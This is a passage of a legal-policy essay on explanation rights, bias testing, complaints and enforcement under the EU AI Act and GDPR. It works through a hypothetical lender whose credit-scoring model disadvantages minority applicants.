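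The lender example supports this argument, because an authority could learn from a table what accurate letters would not reveal, however many were sent. Metikoš's description of explanations as a "procedural sedative" also fits, since the applicant now has a clear, polite reason for the refusal and may well decide that the lender treated her fairly.

The best reply is the authorities' record, much of which Söderlund describes. Most data protection authorities have reported that they lack the staff, money and technical means to do their work. The privacy group noyb calculated in January 2025 that only 1.3% of their cases end in a fine. Some complaints are unfounded and others end with a correction, so that figure doesn't prove neglect by itself. But in noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that fines against their own company were a strong motive to comply, so rare fines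 probably weaken the law.

The leading cases on explanation also show why individuals need rights of their own. The Hessian authority sided with SCHUFA against OQ, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the order in CK's favour. Both women challenged these decisions in court, and the resulting rulings now help other people. Neither case would have reached the courts if authorities alone had been able to act.

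### Causes and reasons

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that knowing how a model reaches its results isn't enough to judge whether it should reach them that way. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has also insisted that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. On this view, the lender owes the applicant a justification that meets the legal standards, and a correct list of the decision's causes isn't enough.

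Under EU equality law, if a lender uses a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, it has to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. "You have only two years in your job" explains why a loan was refused but shows none of this. The lender would need evidence that time in the job predicts repayment, including among minority applicants, and that no less harmful criterion would work as well.

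Demková argues that courts should read Article 86 of the AI Act together with the duty to give reasons that public authorities already have. In one example, an immigration officer refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system. The officer could truthfully say that the search led to the refusal and that somebody checked the result by hand. The traveller would still not know how to defend himself, and the officer couldn't tell him whether the result came from discriminatory profiling. Demková thinks the officer should ask the provider, the EU border agency Frontex, before answering.

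However, a justification without a causal account is easy to invent. A lender could say that it refused someone because of her low income, which is a lawful reason, when the points for time in the job had decided the outcome. Nobody can judge whether the stated reason was the real one without knowing what the model did. A private lender is also free to refuse many loans without any special justification, and the causal account helps to show whether a legal standard, such as the ban on indirect discrimination, applies.

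### Testing without explaining

Drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work and are safe enough. A similar argument for AI is that authorities can establish error and bias from results alone. The AI Act partly follows this approach. Under Article 74(13), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a market surveillance authority may see a system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation or these have proved insufficient.

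In the lender's case, testing shows that something is wrong better than any explanation does. But choices made in testing can hide the problem. Suppose the lender publishes only the last row of the table, which shows that borrowers from both groups default at the same 5% rate, and calls its model fair. This figure leaves out everyone the lender refused, who are the people with a reason to complain.

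Outside a trial like this one, nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. An auditor can compare refusal rates, but the lender may answer that minority applicants are a greater risk. To settle the matter, the lender would have to approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses. A regulator could reasonably ask a large bank to do this with small loans, although the test shouldn't push people into debts they can't afford.

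An audit also has to reach somebody with power. If the lender's own data scientist produces the table and a manager files it, Bovens's second and third steps never happen. But the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements, so the data scientist could take the table to an authority.

### Do human decision-makers get off more lightly?

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demands for explainable AI apply a double standard. A loan officer can't describe everything that went on in her head when she refused someone, and the reason she gives may not be the one that moved her. They argued that if the law accepts ordinary reasons from her, it shouldn't demand a full account of a model's inner workings.

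*The Right to Explanation* applies the same right to human and automated decisions, which avoids a double standard. Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which an entirely human bureaucracy arrests and executes a man without telling him the charge. The argument covers any institution whose fairness depends on people being able to speak up for themselves.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, points out that societies cope with fallible human decision-makers by setting standards, opening procedures to scrutiny and allowing appeals. Douglas doubts that post-hoc explanations can support the same safeguards, and would therefore allow full automation only with interpretable models. Even then, Douglas would never allow it for predictions that depend on what people choose to do, such as whether they will repay a car loan.

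Zerilli and his co-authors are right that nobody should demand a complete account of a neural network just because it is a machine. But it is reasonable to demand more testing of a model than of one officer, because the model repeats the same mistake in every branch and the bank can easily rerun it on altered files.

The lender's case suggests how to treat human and automated decisions alike. If 20 loan officers had together refused minority applicants twice as often as others, 20 sincere explanations wouldn't settle whether they had discriminated. A court would want to see the refusal rates for each group. It should want the same figures when a model makes the decisions, and the bank is responsible for the decisions in either case.

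### What happens to a complaint

EU law contains parts of all these approaches, but doesn't connect them well. Article 85 of the AI Act is the easiest part for an applicant to use. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant needn't be the affected person, so a consumer organisation could complain about the lender too.

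The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. The drafters may have thought this sufficient because they assumed that EU and national law already provide effective remedies (European Commission, *Recital 170*). Demková calls the article an "insignificant consolidation". That description seems fair given that, under the GDPR, OQ could take the data protection authority to court over its handling of her complaint.

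The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* nevertheless describes individual complaints as "essential" to effective enforcement. In the lender's case, the people best placed to complain have correct letters and no sign of an infringement, so they probably never complain.

### What the authorities can find out

If an authority does investigate, providers must give it full access to their documentation and to the data they used for training, validation and testing. The authority can order corrections or take a system off the market. Under Article 82, it can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so the lender could face such a demand even if its paperwork were perfect and its letters accurate.

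The Commission says that these authorities should be independent and impartial, but Söderlund notes that they lack the guaranteed independence of data protection authorities. This matters most where the state itself uses the system, as in policing.

The authority may also find that nobody has the data it needs. If a software company built the scoring model, its files describe past borrowers, while the bank has the records of who applied and whom the model refused. The bank has to cooperate, but it has probably never asked applicants about their ethnic origin, data that the GDPR treats as sensitive.

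The European Union's July amendment deals with part of this problem. The new Article 4a lets deployers, such as banks, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. It also states that deployers have no obligation to do this, so a bank can choose not to check for such bias.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but they may not give other parties access to any sensitive data they use for this. This protects people's privacy. It can also leave both the software company and the bank unable to compare refusals by ethnic origin, because only the company has data on ethnic origin and only the bank knows whom it refused. The company could still send the bank its overall results, and a careful bank would insist on them in the contract. Sex and age aren't sensitive data in this sense, so a bank can already compare its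 refusals by either.

Equality bodies can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system under Article 77(3) if the documentation they obtain doesn't show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights. The test could produce something like the lender's table. But equality bodies must keep business secrets confidential, and the Act doesn't specify whether refusal rates by group count as secrets. The refused applicant might therefore never see those figures, even if they need them in court.

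The chain is longer when a recruitment company builds its CV-screening tool on another company's language model. If the national authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The rejected candidate has no such right, and the employer has to rely on its contract.

### Going to court together

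A single applicant will rarely find it worthwhile to sue over a small loan. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), amends Directive 2020/1828 on representative actions. That directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers to stop an infringement and to obtain redress. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the organisation has presented what it could reasonably obtain.

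Under the directive, a consumer organisation could combine evidence that the other routes keep separate. It could collect refusal letters from applicants, notice how often they mention time in the job, and ask a court to order the lender to disclose its figures. It is uncertain whether the organisation could obtain enough evidence to get that far. Because the directive protects consumers, it is of little use to job applicants rejected by a CV-screening tool.

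Compensation is even harder to get. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which according to Söderlund would have covered harm from discriminatory algorithmic decisions and shifted the burden of proof to developers in some high-risk cases. The revised product liability rules cover defective products and material damage. Equality law shifts the burden of proof to the lender once there are facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant's letter doesn't contain those facts.

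### Impact assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen CVs doesn't normally have to do this assessment.

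The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when it considers that any of these details have changed. This duty, too, starts only in December 2027.

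*The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the July amendment a "rollback" of safeguards before they even apply. For impact assessments, the delay is more serious than the provision that lets a bank reuse relevant parts of the assessment it has already made under data protection law. Reuse saves work and needn't make the new assessment worse.

A bigger weakness, present from the start, is that Article 27 requires the bank to describe risks but not to measure them. The bank could write that recent migrants "may be disadvantaged by short employment histories" without ever counting how many it refuses. Refused applicants wouldn't see even that sentence, because Article 27 doesn't require the bank to send them the assessment.

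The AI Office could still improve this through the questionnaire it has to write for deployers. It could ask lenders for refusal and repayment rates by group wherever they lawfully have the data, and ask them to explain why where they don't. An authority with the power to act would then receive the figures without waiting for an applicant to complain.
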